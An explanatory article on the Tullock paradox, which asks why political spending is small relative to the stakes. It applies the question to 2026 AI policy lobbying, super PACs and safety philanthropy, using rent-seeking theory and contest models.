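# Why so little money goes into shaping AI policy compared with what is at stake

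## What is the Tullock paradox?

The Tullock paradox is the observation that interest groups spend far less on political influence than the policies they seek are worth. It is named after Gordon Tullock, an American economist who asked in 1972 why there was so little money in US politics. The same question now arises over artificial intelligence (AI) policy. Spending by companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and by donors who fear a catastrophe, is growing fast but is still small compared with what is at stake.

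The usual example is sugar. The US government keeps domestic sugar prices above the world price through import restrictions and a loan programme, and in 1985 the House of Representatives voted 267 to 146 to continue this support. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) cites an estimate by the economist Thomas Stratmann that a $3,000 contribution from the sugar industry almost guaranteed a yes vote, and that without the industry's money the measure would have lost 203 to 210. By that estimate, the industry gained 64 votes for $192,000. The paper puts the transfer from consumers to the industry at $1.1 billion a year, or more than $5 billion over five years. On these figures, each dollar contributed brought in more than $26,000 over five years.

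The $1.1 billion in that ratio comes from *Sugar Program* (1993), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress. The report put the cost to sweetener users at $1.4 billion a year, of which about 40 percent went to sugar producers and $548 million to makers of high-fructose corn syrup, a substitute that sells better when sugar is expensive. Those two shares add up to about $1.1 billion, so that figure seems to include corn syrup, and the sugar producers' own gain was probably about half as big. Even half the gain leaves a ratio of more than 14,000 to one. The benefits were also concentrated, with 17 cane farms collecting about 58 percent of the cane growers' benefits in 1991. Whether the money bought the votes is disputed, and Abler's *Campaign Contributions and House Voting on Sugar and Dairy Legislation* (1991) found that it did not. The programme is still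 running, and GAO's *Sugar Program* (2023) estimated its value to farmers at $1.4 billion to $2.7 billion a year.

### Rents and rent seeking

Economists call the sugar growers' gain a rent, meaning a gain from a favourable government decision rather than from producing something of value. Rents can come from tariffs, subsidies, exclusive licences, or regulations that burden a competitor. Rent seeking is spending resources to obtain or protect a rent.

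Tullock described rent-seeking in 1967, although another economist, Anne Krueger, coined the name in 1974. He was responding to a 1954 paper in which Arnold Harberger calculated that monopoly cost the US economy only about a thousandth of its yearly output. Harberger counted the purchases that buyers give up when a monopolist raises the price, but not the monopolist's extra profit, because that money only moves from buyers to the monopolist. Tullock replied that firms compete for that profit. If a government can grant a monopoly worth $10 million, firms will pay lawyers and lobbyists to win it, and that work produces nothing. With enough competition, the spending could add up to the full $10 million.

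Krueger's estimates suggested that such prizes could be very large. According to Henderson, the editor of the *Concise Encyclopedia of Economics*, Krueger found that rents from regulation in India equalled 7.3 percent of national income in 1964, and that rents from import licences alone in Turkey were about 15 percent of gross national product in 1968.

Some economists later called almost any competition rent seeking. Tullock (2005), in *The Rent-Seeking Society*, wanted to keep the term for lobbying that wins special privileges and leaves society poorer. By that definition, neither a company that lobbies against a harmful law nor a donor who funds a campaign for a good one is rent seeking. The paradox still applies to them, because it concerns how much people spend compared with what they stand to gain or lose.

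### Tullock's question

Tullock's theory predicted that rents would attract spending up to their full value. A government that hands out hundreds of billions of dollars should therefore have an influence industry of roughly that size around it, but Tullock saw nothing close to that. As Hillman and Ursprung recount in *Where are the Rent Seekers?* (2016), he kept returning to the gap for two decades, although it cast doubt on the practical importance of his own discovery.

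Campaign spending in the United States was about $200 million in 1972. Ansolabehere and colleagues calculate that an investment of that size, at a reasonable rate of return, would have earned at most $250 million to $300 million over time. So either donors were earning an extremely high return, or their money was buying only a small fraction of what the government had to give.

Very high returns on political spending should not last. If a company spends $1 million on influence and reliably gets $100 million back, it should keep spending until the last million brings in about as much as it would earn in a new factory. Other companies should notice and seek favours of their own, or try to take away the first company's, and officials with several bidders could ask for more. Each of these responses pushes the return down towards the ordinary rate. Yet Ansolabehere and colleagues note that in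 2000, 40 percent of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, did not even have a committee for making campaign contributions.

The argument depends on the marginal return, the extra benefit from one more dollar, but the sugar ratio is an average. Once the growers had their majority, another $3,000 might have bought them nothing. A huge average return is therefore compatible with sensible spending if the next dollar would have been wasted, though that leaves the puzzle of why it would have been. Francesco Parisi, a law professor, goes further in Cato Unbound's *The Political Advocacy Paradox*. He doubts that the ordinary rate of return is a useful benchmark for politics, which he treats as a contest whose losers do not get their money back.

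The gap had not closed by the end of the century. Candidates, parties and organisations raised and spent about $3 billion on the national elections of 2000, a year in which the federal government spent $2 trillion. That is 15 cents for every $100. Ansolabehere and colleagues also compared particular industries with what each received:

| Industry | Campaign contributions, 2000 | Government money or support |
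|---|---|---|
| Defence contractors | $13.2 million | $134 billion in procurement contracts (2000) |
| Crop producers and processors | $3.3 million | $22.1 billion in loans and price supports (2000) |
| Dairy producers | $1.3 million | almost $1 billion in price supports (2002 farm act) |
| Oil and gas | $33.6 million | $1.7 billion in energy subsidies (1999) |

The right-hand column overstates the rents, in some rows by a lot. A defence contractor has to build the aircraft, so its rent is only the profit beyond what a competitive sale would have earned. Much of the $2 trillion was never open to bidding by interest groups. The left-hand figure in the national comparison is also too high, because individuals gave nearly $2.4 billion of the $3 billion, in contributions averaging about $115.

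Contributions are also the smaller part of what organised groups spend. In 1997 and 1998 interest groups spent $3 billion on lobbying, ten times the $300 million that their committees gave to campaigns. Counting only contributions makes the paradox look about ten times worse than it is for these groups, and the $192,000 in the sugar case also leaves out lobbying. But the puzzle remains when lobbying is included. Campaigns and lobbying together cost some $6 billion over two years, about 0.3 percent of one year's federal spending. In *Too Much Dark Money In Almonds*, the blogger Scott Alexander made a similar estimate for 2018 that included think tanks and advocacy groups, and his total was below the $12 billion a year that the US almond industry earns.

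### The channels of influence

Lobbying is direct communication with officials or their staff to influence policy. A company can pay for it out of its own funds, and a 1995 law provides for public disclosure of the spending.

US law restricts campaign money more tightly. A company may not give its own money to a candidate for federal office, but it can set up a political action committee, or PAC, which collects voluntary donations, mostly from the company's managers, and gives them to candidates. In 2000, a PAC could give each candidate at most $10,000 over a two-year election cycle.

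No such ceiling applies to independent expenditures, which are election spending for or against a candidate that is not coordinated with a campaign. The Supreme Court struck down limits on them in 1976. Super PACs, a type of committee that dates from 2010, specialise in this spending. They may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections, but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them.

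Two kinds of nonprofit, each named after a section of the tax code, can also spend money to influence policy. A 501(c)(3) is a charity whose donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income. It may lobby only within limits and may not take part in elections. A 501(c)(4) is an advocacy group that may lobby freely, may do some election work and need not name its donors publicly, but its donors get no deduction. The same people can fund research through a charity, lobbying through a 501(c)(4) and advertisements through a super PAC, so a figure for any one channel can miss most of what they spend.

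An industry may use these channels to bring about regulatory capture, in which a regulated industry steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own.

### Two kinds of spender in AI policy

Companies and investors with profits at stake are one side of the spending on AI policy. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, describes their aim in the 2026 congressional elections as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them. The other side is mostly donors who believe AI could do catastrophic harm. They fund safety advocacy, which tries to persuade the public or officials to back rules that reduce serious risks from AI. The money is no longer trivial, as the two leading AI super PAC networks, Leading the Future and its rival Public First, spent $50.7 million in the 2026 primaries, according to a count by The Intercept cited in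 Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

Political scientists already draw a similar distinction. In a 2013 reply to Smith in *Public Choice and Political Advocacy*, Ansolabehere separated investors, who expect something in return for their money, from consumers, who give for the intrinsic value of taking part in politics. An AI company is an investor. A donor to AI safety fits neither category well, because they want a result, as an investor does, but everyone would share the benefit.

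AI companies and safety donors may therefore underspend for different reasons. A company can in principle pay for influence out of the profits it brings, and can weigh hiring a lobbyist against hiring an engineer. If it still spends little, perhaps the lobbyist achieves little, or perhaps rivals would get much of the gain, since a federal law that blocks state AI rules helps every AI company, whoever paid for it. Preventing a catastrophe earns a donor no revenue, so someone who cares only about their own safety has almost no reason to pay for everyone's. A donor who does care about everyone's safety has reason to give a great deal, but could also give it to technical research, and the safety field seems to lean that way. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* estimates that the United States has about 3.6 researchers for each advocate.

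### Candidate explanations

Scholars and people who work in politics have proposed many answers to Tullock's question. Several of them could be true at once.

- Money may change policy very little, because legislators mostly follow their voters, their party and their own beliefs, which is how Ansolabehere and colleagues read the voting record of Congress.
- Most campaign money may be a form of consumption, like a gift to charity, so that its givers never calculated a return in the first place.
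- Each company or donor may be free riding, that is, leaving others to pay for a result from which it benefits anyway.
- Legal limits on contributions, and on what charities may do, may hold the money down.
- A credible promise or threat to spend may move politicians before anyone has to spend much.
- Nobody can enforce a political bargain in court, as Smith points out, so a buyer of influence runs a large risk of getting nothing and will pay less.
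- Access may be cheap, because officials need information that companies have.
- Politicians who compete with one another for contributions may sell their favours at a low price.
- Voters may punish open favours, which forces politicians to grant disguised and wasteful ones that leave less for the recipient; in Tullock's example, which Hillman and Ursprung retell, a city subsidises near-empty bus routes instead of simply raising the drivers' pay.
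- Where strong rivals fight over the same prize, the expected return may be so poor that some of them stay out.
- Lobbying may yield less as it grows, and some people find it distasteful; Tullock suggested both.
- Among donors who fear AI, status and the habits of funders may favour research over advocacy.

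## How much is spent on shaping AI policy?

Public records support an estimate of roughly $330 million for spending on shaping AI policy in the United States in 2026. About $79 million of that is super PAC spending on congressional races. The other $250 million or so is federal lobbying on AI, which is a rough and fairly generous estimate because companies do not have to report how much of their lobbying concerns AI. Philanthropists who worry about AI risk expect to give away several times as much in the same year, but most of that money seems to go to research.

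| Spender | Channel | Period | Amount | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Federal lobbying, all subjects | July–September 2026 | $5.9 million | State lobbying, unregistered advisers |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia | Federal lobbying, all subjects | July–September 2026 | About $7.5 million | The same, though it may count some fees twice |
| 11 large technology companies and their trade associations | Federal lobbying, all subjects | January–June 2026 | $41.8 million | Smaller companies, other industries |
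| Clients of outside lobbying firms | Fees on filings that mention AI | 2025 | Almost $130 million | Companies' in-house lobbyists |
| AI super PACs | Congressional elections | 2025–26 | $79 million | State races, nonprofits' own advertising |
| Meta | Its own super PACs, mainly for state politics | 2025–26 | $45 million and $65 million | How much of the money the PACs have spent |
| Anthropic | Gifts to Public First Action | February and July 2026 | $40 million | Personal donations by its staff |
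| AI safety funders | Grants | 2025 | About $570 million | Funders who publish nothing; the share for advocacy |
| AI safety funders | Grants (expected) | 2026 | About $1.85 billion | The same |

### Federal lobbying

Companies that lobby the federal government report their spending every quarter. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million between July and September 2026, the most of any big technology company. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, citing Bloomberg, puts Meta's 2025 total at $26.29 million, more than any other company in any industry. Amazon spent $17.89 million that year, Alphabet (Google's parent) $13.10 million and Microsoft $9.36 million.

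The companies that depend most on AI spend less, but their lobbying budgets are growing much faster. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million between them in the third quarter of 2026, 61 percent more than a year earlier. They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in the first nine months of 2026. Four years ago none of the three had a federal lobbyist. Anthropic's spending rose from $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to $1.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026).

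POGO's total does not match other counts. It was 23 percent higher than in the second quarter, which implies about $6.1 million for that quarter. But Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) gives second-quarter figures of $1.97 million for Anthropic, $1.25 million for Nvidia and $1.2 million for OpenAI, which add up to $4.42 million. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) gives nearly the same numbers for Anthropic and OpenAI.

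The most likely explanation is double counting. A company with its own lobbyists must report all its federal lobbying spending, including fees to outside firms, and those firms report the same fees as income. Issue One's figures appear to come from the companies' own reports. If POGO added the outside firms' reports to these, its total would be too high. This is a guess based on the size of the gap, and late or amended filings could explain some of it. If the guess is right, the three companies' third-quarter spending was probably closer to $5.4 million. The growth rates should be accurate either way, provided POGO used the same method each quarter.

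Estimates also differ for the larger companies. Issue One puts Alphabet's second-quarter lobbying spending at $5.3 million, while Axios puts Google's at $3.57 million, perhaps because Google files under more than one company name. Issue One counts $41.8 million in lobbying spending by a group of 11 technology companies and their trade associations in the first half of 2026, up 10 percent from a year earlier.

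These totals all cover more than AI policy. Meta's lobbyists also worked on child safety, privacy and energy, and lobbying reports don't divide the money by subject. In *Feeling the Elephant*, the blogger cainhillier cites a $60,000 payment from Microsoft to a lobbying firm in late 2024. The firm's report listed AI alongside cloud computing, supply chains, privacy, government surveillance, antitrust and two patent bills. Nobody outside the two companies can tell how much of the work concerned AI.

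Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* approached the problem from the other direction. It searched lobbying reports for words related to AI and added up the fees that clients paid to outside firms on every report that matched. The result was almost $130 million for 2025. This is a different quantity from the company totals, for three reasons:

- It leaves out reports that companies file for themselves, and so misses their in-house lobbyists.
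- It counts the whole fee on a matching report, even if AI was one subject among ten. The search terms were also broad, and included "big data", "robotics" and "smart glasses".
- It covers every client, including opponents of the AI companies. The Recording Industry Association of America, which wants stronger copyright protection against AI, paid lobbyists more than $1 million.

The figure is still useful for showing growth. Lobbying firms earned almost $420 million from AI-related work between 2019 and 2025, nearly $300 million of it from 2023 on. That leaves about $120 million for the four years from 2019 to 2022, less than the firms earned in 2025 alone. Public Citizen's *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI* found that more than 3,500 lobbyists worked on AI at least once in 2025, up nearly 170 percent in three years.

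*K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026), a newer Bloomberg Government analysis, reports more than $53 million of AI lobbying revenue in the first quarter of 2026, up 36 percent from a year earlier. That implies about $39 million for the first quarter of 2025, yet the earlier analysis reported a record $37.2 million for the fourth quarter of 2025. The definition must have changed between the two analyses, so their figures do not belong to the same series.

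The $250 million estimate for 2026 combines these sources. Outside firms' fees of $130 million would reach about $177 million if they grew by 36 percent. Meta, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia together reported about $72 million of lobbying on all subjects in 2025, which would rise to $79 million with 10 percent growth. The sum counts some fees twice and includes a lot of work unrelated to AI. It leaves out every other company's in-house lobbyists but is probably still too high.

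### Election spending

News reports about AI super PACs often quote the money a group has raised, which can be several times what it has spent.

Leading the Future, the industry network that wants light regulation, said that it and its affiliates had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 and had $70 million in cash (NOTUS, 2026). Filings with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which oversees federal campaign finance, showed only $50.8 million raised and $49.6 million in cash, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). Affiliated nonprofits, which do not report their funds to the FEC, probably held the other $20 million in cash. The remaining $54 million of the gap in money raised was either money the nonprofits had already spent or money donors had only promised.

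By April 2026 the network's announced total had passed $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The filings at that time added up to $75.8 million, according to Citation Needed, Molly White's newsletter tracking technology money in politics.

On the other side, Public First Action, the 501(c)(4) behind the Public First network, said in June that it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Another gift from Anthropic in July brought its total to more than $100 million. Together, the two networks have announced more than $240 million.

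AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to a count from White's tracker cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). That is about a third of what the two networks said they had raised. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) puts combined spending by AI and cryptocurrency super PACs at $250 million, with $170 million from cryptocurrency, which leaves a consistent $80 million for AI. The AI groups therefore spent less than half as much as the cryptocurrency industry, whose methods Leading the Future copied.

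Leading the Future spent $24.7 million on candidates by the middle of the year and about $10 million in the general election, and it finished the election with just over $20 million. Subtracting these amounts from $140 million leaves about $85 million unaccounted for. Some of that presumably went on state races, issue advertising and staff, and some may never have arrived.

The records can also mislead because super PACs have to report large election spending within a day or two but report donations only at longer intervals. At one point Citation Needed's tracker showed that Public First's super PACs had raised $9.2 million and spent $20.8 million. Public First Action had in fact given the network's Democratic super PAC nearly $10 million in the second quarter, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

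Meta runs its own super PACs, which mostly work on state politics and so fall outside the $79 million. Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* lists $45 million for one of them and $65 million for two others. If those sums do not overlap, Meta has committed $110 million, more than all the AI super PACs spent on Congress.

### Money on the safety side

AI safety funders gave about $570 million in 2025, going by a list that Manifund, a grantmaking platform, compiled from their public statements and its own estimates. Coefficient Giving, the largest, accounted for $409 million. The list also includes each funder's expected giving for 2026, and these forecasts add up to about $1.85 billion:

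| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | Not given | $100 million |
| Eight smaller funders | About $67 million | About $200 million |

Both totals are approximate, because some funders give to others on the list, so a little money is counted twice, and a planned $1 billion may not all be given. But funding has grown. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts its 2024 commitments to technical safety, security and training new people for the field at $168 million. That is less than half of its 2025 figure on Manifund's list, although the two figures may not cover the same grants.

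It is much less clear how much of this pays for advocacy. We can estimate a ceiling from the earlier figure of 3.6 researchers per advocate. If spending were proportional to headcount, advocacy would get about 22 percent, or roughly $125 million in 2025 and $400 million in 2026. The real share is probably lower, since technical research also needs expensive computing.

Some of the largest sums for advocacy come from an AI company. Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February and another $20 million in July, on condition that none of it went to influencing elections (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic also lobbies for its own commercial interests, and the OpenAI Foundation is tied to OpenAI, whose president helps fund Leading the Future. The money therefore can't be divided cleanly into an industry side and a safety side.

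### The European Union

The EU's Transparency Register gives less detail, because organisations that lobby the EU institutions declare their costs once a year, usually as a range, and do not break them down by subject. In October 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, added up the entries for the digital industry and got €151 million a year, up from €113 million in 2023. Meta was the largest spender at about €10 million, well under half of what it spent in Washington in 2025.

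That total covers all digital policy, including competition and privacy law, so the part for AI must be much smaller. It also leaves out lobbying of national governments. The EU has no equivalent of a super PAC, so lobbying makes up more of the visible spending there. Even so, nothing in the register suggests that Europe has enough hidden spending to change the overall picture.

### Could hidden money explain the gap?

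Plenty of money may go into shaping AI policy, with most of it missing from the records. Bloomberg Government calls the full amount impossible to quantify, but generous assumptions about each hidden channel can show how large the total could be.

**Undisclosed donors.** Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?* explains that a 501(c)(4) can keep its donors private and need not publish how much it has raised and spent until it files a yearly tax return. Donor secrecy alone does not make the total too low, because a super PAC that receives the money must still report spending it. But the total omits what the nonprofits spend themselves, for example on issue advertising. Leading the Future announced about $65 million more in fundraising than it reported in filings. Public First Action had raised about $80 million more than its super PACs had spent by mid-year. If all of this money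 was real and the groups spent it, the total would rise by about $145 million.

Some of this money may well not be real. The $100 million push in the title of Transformer's article belongs to Innovation Council Action, another 501(c)(4), and Transformer found no record of the group spending directly on federal elections or giving to federal PACs.

Some hidden payments do not affect the total. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny, and a watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules. The arrangement makes it harder to see who ultimately received the money, but the super PACs had already reported paying it out.

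**State politics.** Each state keeps its own lobbying records, and there is no national total for AI. If state lobbying on AI costs as much as federal lobbying, which is probably an overestimate, it would add $250 million. Meta's super PACs would add at most another $110 million.

Some spending on shaping AI policy is not disclosed, because federal law requires people to register as lobbyists only if they contact officials more than once and spend at least a fifth of their time for a client on lobbying. Someone who plans a campaign but leaves the meetings to others can avoid registering. Bloomberg Government gives the example of TurbineOne, a defence AI company that gets help with its AI messaging from the lobbying firm Forbes Tate Partners. The firm has not registered to lobby for TurbineOne, so the fees do not appear anywhere. If spending on unregistered work equalled spending on registered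 lobbying, it would add $250 million to the total.

**Think tanks.** Companies can fund policy research without disclosing it, and many think tanks do not publish the size of each donation, so a round $100 million a year for industry money is only a guess. The $400 million ceiling for advocacy already includes think tanks that safety donors support.

**Corporate charity** is the hidden channel with the best evidence. *Tax-Exempt Lobbying*, a 2020 paper by Marianne Bertrand, Matilde Bombardini, Raymond Fisman and Francesco Trebbi, studied the charitable foundations of large US companies. When a member of Congress joined a committee that mattered to a company, the company's foundation gave more to charities in that member's district, much as its PAC gave more to the member. Foundations were also more likely to support charities that had a member of Congress on the board.

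The economists estimated that about 6 percent of corporate giving was politically motivated, an amount equal to 2.5 times companies' PAC contributions and 35 percent of federal lobbying spending. Giving through a foundation also has a tax advantage that ordinary lobbying does not. If the 35 percent ratio held for AI, it would add about $90 million. The estimate fits Microsoft or Google better than OpenAI and Anthropic, which are much younger than the companies in the study and may not give in the same way.

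Charitable giving can also buy support that looks independent. *Hall of Mirrors*, a 2021 paper by the same economists and Brad Hackinen, found that a nonprofit was more likely to comment on a proposed federal rule soon after receiving a grant from a company that commented on the same rule. The two comments also tended to be similar. An official who reads both may think the company and the nonprofit reached the same view independently.

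| Hidden channel | Possible addition |
|---|---|
| Nonprofits' own spending | $145 million |
| State lobbying and Meta's super PACs | $360 million |
| Unregistered advisers | $250 million |
| Industry money for think tanks | $100 million |
| Politically motivated corporate charity | $90 million |
| Safety advocacy paid for by philanthropy | $400 million |

These additions come to about $1.35 billion, which would raise the 2026 total from $330 million to about $1.7 billion. The actual total could therefore be five times the visible figure. The count also excludes some money that goes to groups with wider aims. For example, no tally of AI super PACs would include the $25 million that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump.

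Even $1.7 billion is small compared with the value of the companies involved. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) values OpenAI and Anthropic at close to $1 trillion each, so the total is less than 0.1 percent of their combined value. Most of that value would survive almost any plausible regulation, and not all of it is economic rent. But if policy could raise or lower it by only 1 percent, that would be worth about $20 billion to the two companies, which is 60 times the visible spending and about 12 times the $1.7 billion total, which includes every generous assumption. Hidden money narrows the gap considerably, but it would have to be far larger than this evidence suggests to close it.

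## How much spending should theory lead us to expect?

Spending on AI policy is low only relative to some expected amount. Economists usually get that amount from a contest model, in which rivals spend to raise their chance of winning a prize and do not get the money back if they lose. The standard version, which Tullock published in 1980, predicts that two equal rivals will each spend a quarter of the prize's value. A decision worth $20 billion to each side would then attract $10 billion in total, about 30 times the visible spending on AI policy in 2026. But the same model can also justify very little spending, and the prize's value is hard to estimate.

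### Tullock's contest model

The contest works like a raffle. Suppose two sides want opposite decisions from a government, and winning is worth V dollars to each of them. One side spends x and the other spends y. The first side's chance of winning is its share of the total:

x / (x + y)

Its expected profit is the prize times that chance, minus the money it spends:

V × x / (x + y) − x

Another dollar is worth spending as long as it adds more than a dollar to the expected prize. The dollar raises the chance of winning by y / (x + y)², so the side should stop when V × y / (x + y)² equals 1. The two sides are equal and reason in the same way, so they spend the same amount. Substituting y = x gives V / (4x) = 1, so x = V/4.

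If the prize is worth $100 million, each side spends $25 million and wins half the time. Each side wins $50 million on average, which leaves $25 million after its spending.

Total spending approaches the full value of the prize as the number of rivals grows. Corchón shows in *The theory of contests* that n equal rivals competing for a prize worth V each spend (n − 1)V/n². Ten rivals would together spend 90 percent of V, close to Tullock's original prediction of 100 percent.

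The result also depends on how much spending affects the chance of winning. *Rents, dissipation and lost treasures* (Dari-Mattiacci and Parisi, 2005) uses a version of the model that raises each side's spending to a power r before calculating its chance of winning. Each side spends rV/4, where V is the value of the prize. If r is 0.01, each spends a quarter of one percent of the prize, because doubling its budget would raise its chance of winning only from 50 to 50.2 percent.

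If r is above 2, spending is so effective that both sides would lose money on average if they always took part. In Dari-Mattiacci and Parisi's solution, each side sometimes stays out. At r = 4, each enters two-thirds of the time, so in one case out of nine neither enters and nobody claims the prize. Parisi later offered this result in Cato Unbound as a reason for low political spending.

It is probably not the main reason in AI policy. Even at r = 4, the two sides spend 89 percent of the prize on average. For that average to fall to 1 percent, r would have to be about 800. A side that outspent its opponent by 1 percent would then win almost every time, and both sides would stay out of about 99 percent of contests. But in AI policy, industry and safety groups both take part regularly.

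Unequal stakes are a more plausible reason for low spending. If winning is worth V₁ to one side and V₂ to the other, Corchón's equations imply that the first side spends V₁²V₂ / (V₁ + V₂)² and wins with probability V₁ / (V₁ + V₂). Suppose a company has $10 billion at stake and its opponents have $100 million. The company spends about $98 million, its opponents spend about $1 million, and the company wins 99 percent of the time. Total spending is only 1 percent of the company's prize because the company needs to spend little to beat opponents with much less at stake.

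### Cheap influence and useless influence

Opponents' money is only part of what a company has to overcome. Voters' opinions, party loyalty and the difficulty of passing any law also matter. We can combine all of these into one number, s, the amount of spending that would have the same effect as this resistance. The company's chance of winning is then x / (x + s), and its best spending is:

x = √(Vs) − s

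This is zero when there is no resistance, rises to a maximum of V/4 when s is also V/4, and falls back to zero when s reaches V. Any spending level below the maximum is therefore optimal at two different levels of resistance. The table shows this for a hypothetical prize of $10 billion.

| Resistance (s) | Best spending (x) | Chance of winning | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| About $1 million | $100 million | 99% | $9.8 billion |
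| $100 million | $900 million | 90% | $8.1 billion |
| $2.5 billion | $2.5 billion | 50% | $2.5 billion |
| $8.1 billion | $900 million | 10% | $100 million |
| About $9.8 billion | $100 million | 1% | About $1 million |

A company that spends $100 million on a $10 billion prize might be buying near-certain victory or a one percent chance of winning, and you can't tell which from those two figures alone. The first case would worry anyone who fears regulatory capture, while in the second the company would lose almost nothing by giving up politics.

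In both cases the company has chosen its best spending level, so the next dollar is worth exactly one dollar. The average dollar returns about $99 of expected prize in the first case and $1.01 in the second. Comparing budgets with stakes therefore cannot settle Tullock's question, which requires evidence on whether political money changes policy.

The formula also assumes that the company knows s. A company that overestimates the resistance may stay out of a contest it could have won cheaply.

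### What belongs in V

V is the difference between a company's profits if it wins and its profits if it loses, over the years the decision would last. Revenue, market value and capital spending all overstate V. Most of a company's revenue would continue under almost any AI law, and much of it goes on costs. Market value reflects profits from every product and every future year. Capital spending on data centres is a cost, and a rule puts that spending at stake only if the rule makes the data centres less useful.

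Maximum fines can mislead too. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites penalties of up to €35 million or 7 percent of global revenue under the European Union's AI Act. For Meta, 7 percent of 2025 revenue would be about $14 billion. But V should include only the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If that chance were one in a thousand, the fine would add $14 million to V.

Share prices offer another way to estimate V, because they move when investors learn that a rule will raise or lower profits. The International Monetary Fund's *Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* looked at share prices around the time the EU proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Companies with both a deeper EU presence and faster AI hiring had higher returns, perhaps because experience with EU rules gave them an advantage. Some companies may therefore gain from a regulation that costs others money, so the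 industry's total compliance costs do not equal the amount it would pay to block the rule.

Companies that only use AI can also have a lot at stake. Italy banned ChatGPT in March 2023, and shares of the Italian companies most exposed to generative AI underperformed by about 8.7 percent during the ban, according to a study by Bertomeu and colleagues that the investment firm Mirova summarises in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*. A ban is much harsher than most AI laws, so the result is closer to an upper limit than to a typical V.

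Even if V is correct, spending may not rise in proportion to it. Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris (2022), in *Rent Dissipation in Simple Tullock Contests*, assume that competitors value each extra dollar of the prize less than the one before. In one version of their model, where value grows with the square root of the prize, a prize 100 times as large attracts only 10 times as much spending. The assumption fits a manager who gets a similar bonus for saving the company $1 billion or $10 billion. It fits shareholders less well, since they should care about the tenth billion almost as much as the first.

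### The stakes in one AI law

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act regulates developers of the most powerful AI models. We can estimate its V from the cost of complying with it and the cost of any delay to new models.

When the law was still a bill, Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, asked several language models to read it and estimate how many hours of work it would require of a developer. The estimates in *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025) ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. Because they come from language models and New York has since amended the bill, they can only suggest the order of magnitude.

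An earlier Rinehart article, *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025), gives hourly rates for similar work. They range from $56.40, a blend of pay for office staff, compliance officers and lawyers, to $395, a market rate for software engineers. Multiplying the hours by these rates gives a cost per developer of $60,000 to $1.1 million in the first year and $16,000 to $632,000 in each later year. The ten-year total is $200,000 to $6.8 million.

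The US Commerce Department expected at most 15 companies to fall under a similar federal reporting rule. If 15 developers had to comply with the RAISE Act, their total cost would be $3 million to $102 million over the decade. The actual number may be lower, because the amended law applies its extra obligations only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

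Fines would not add much. The bill Rinehart studied allowed penalties of $5 million to $15 million, but the maximum in the later version is $3 million for repeat violations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

Delay could cost far more. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and Anthropic took both offline for everyone (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026). Fable 5 returned about two weeks later (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026).

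Suppose a rule delayed a model with sales of $10 billion a year by two weeks. Two weeks of sales are worth $384 million. Many customers would use an older model or wait, so the company might lose from a tenth of that to all of it. One such delay a year would cost the company between $380 million and $3.8 billion over ten years, before subtracting the costs it saves by selling less.

V for a single developer could therefore be anything from $200,000 to almost $4 billion. The low millions are a better guess for the RAISE Act, because its core requirements concern transparency, and publishing a safety plan should not normally take a model off the market. A figure in the billions would be more realistic for a law that required government approval before each release.

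AI companies seem to spend a lot on politics compared with what the RAISE Act would cost them. If complying with it cost the industry $102 million, theory predicts that two equal sides would spend about $51 million in total fighting over it. AI super PACs spent $79 million on Congress, so the industry is clearly worried about more than the cost of complying with New York's law.

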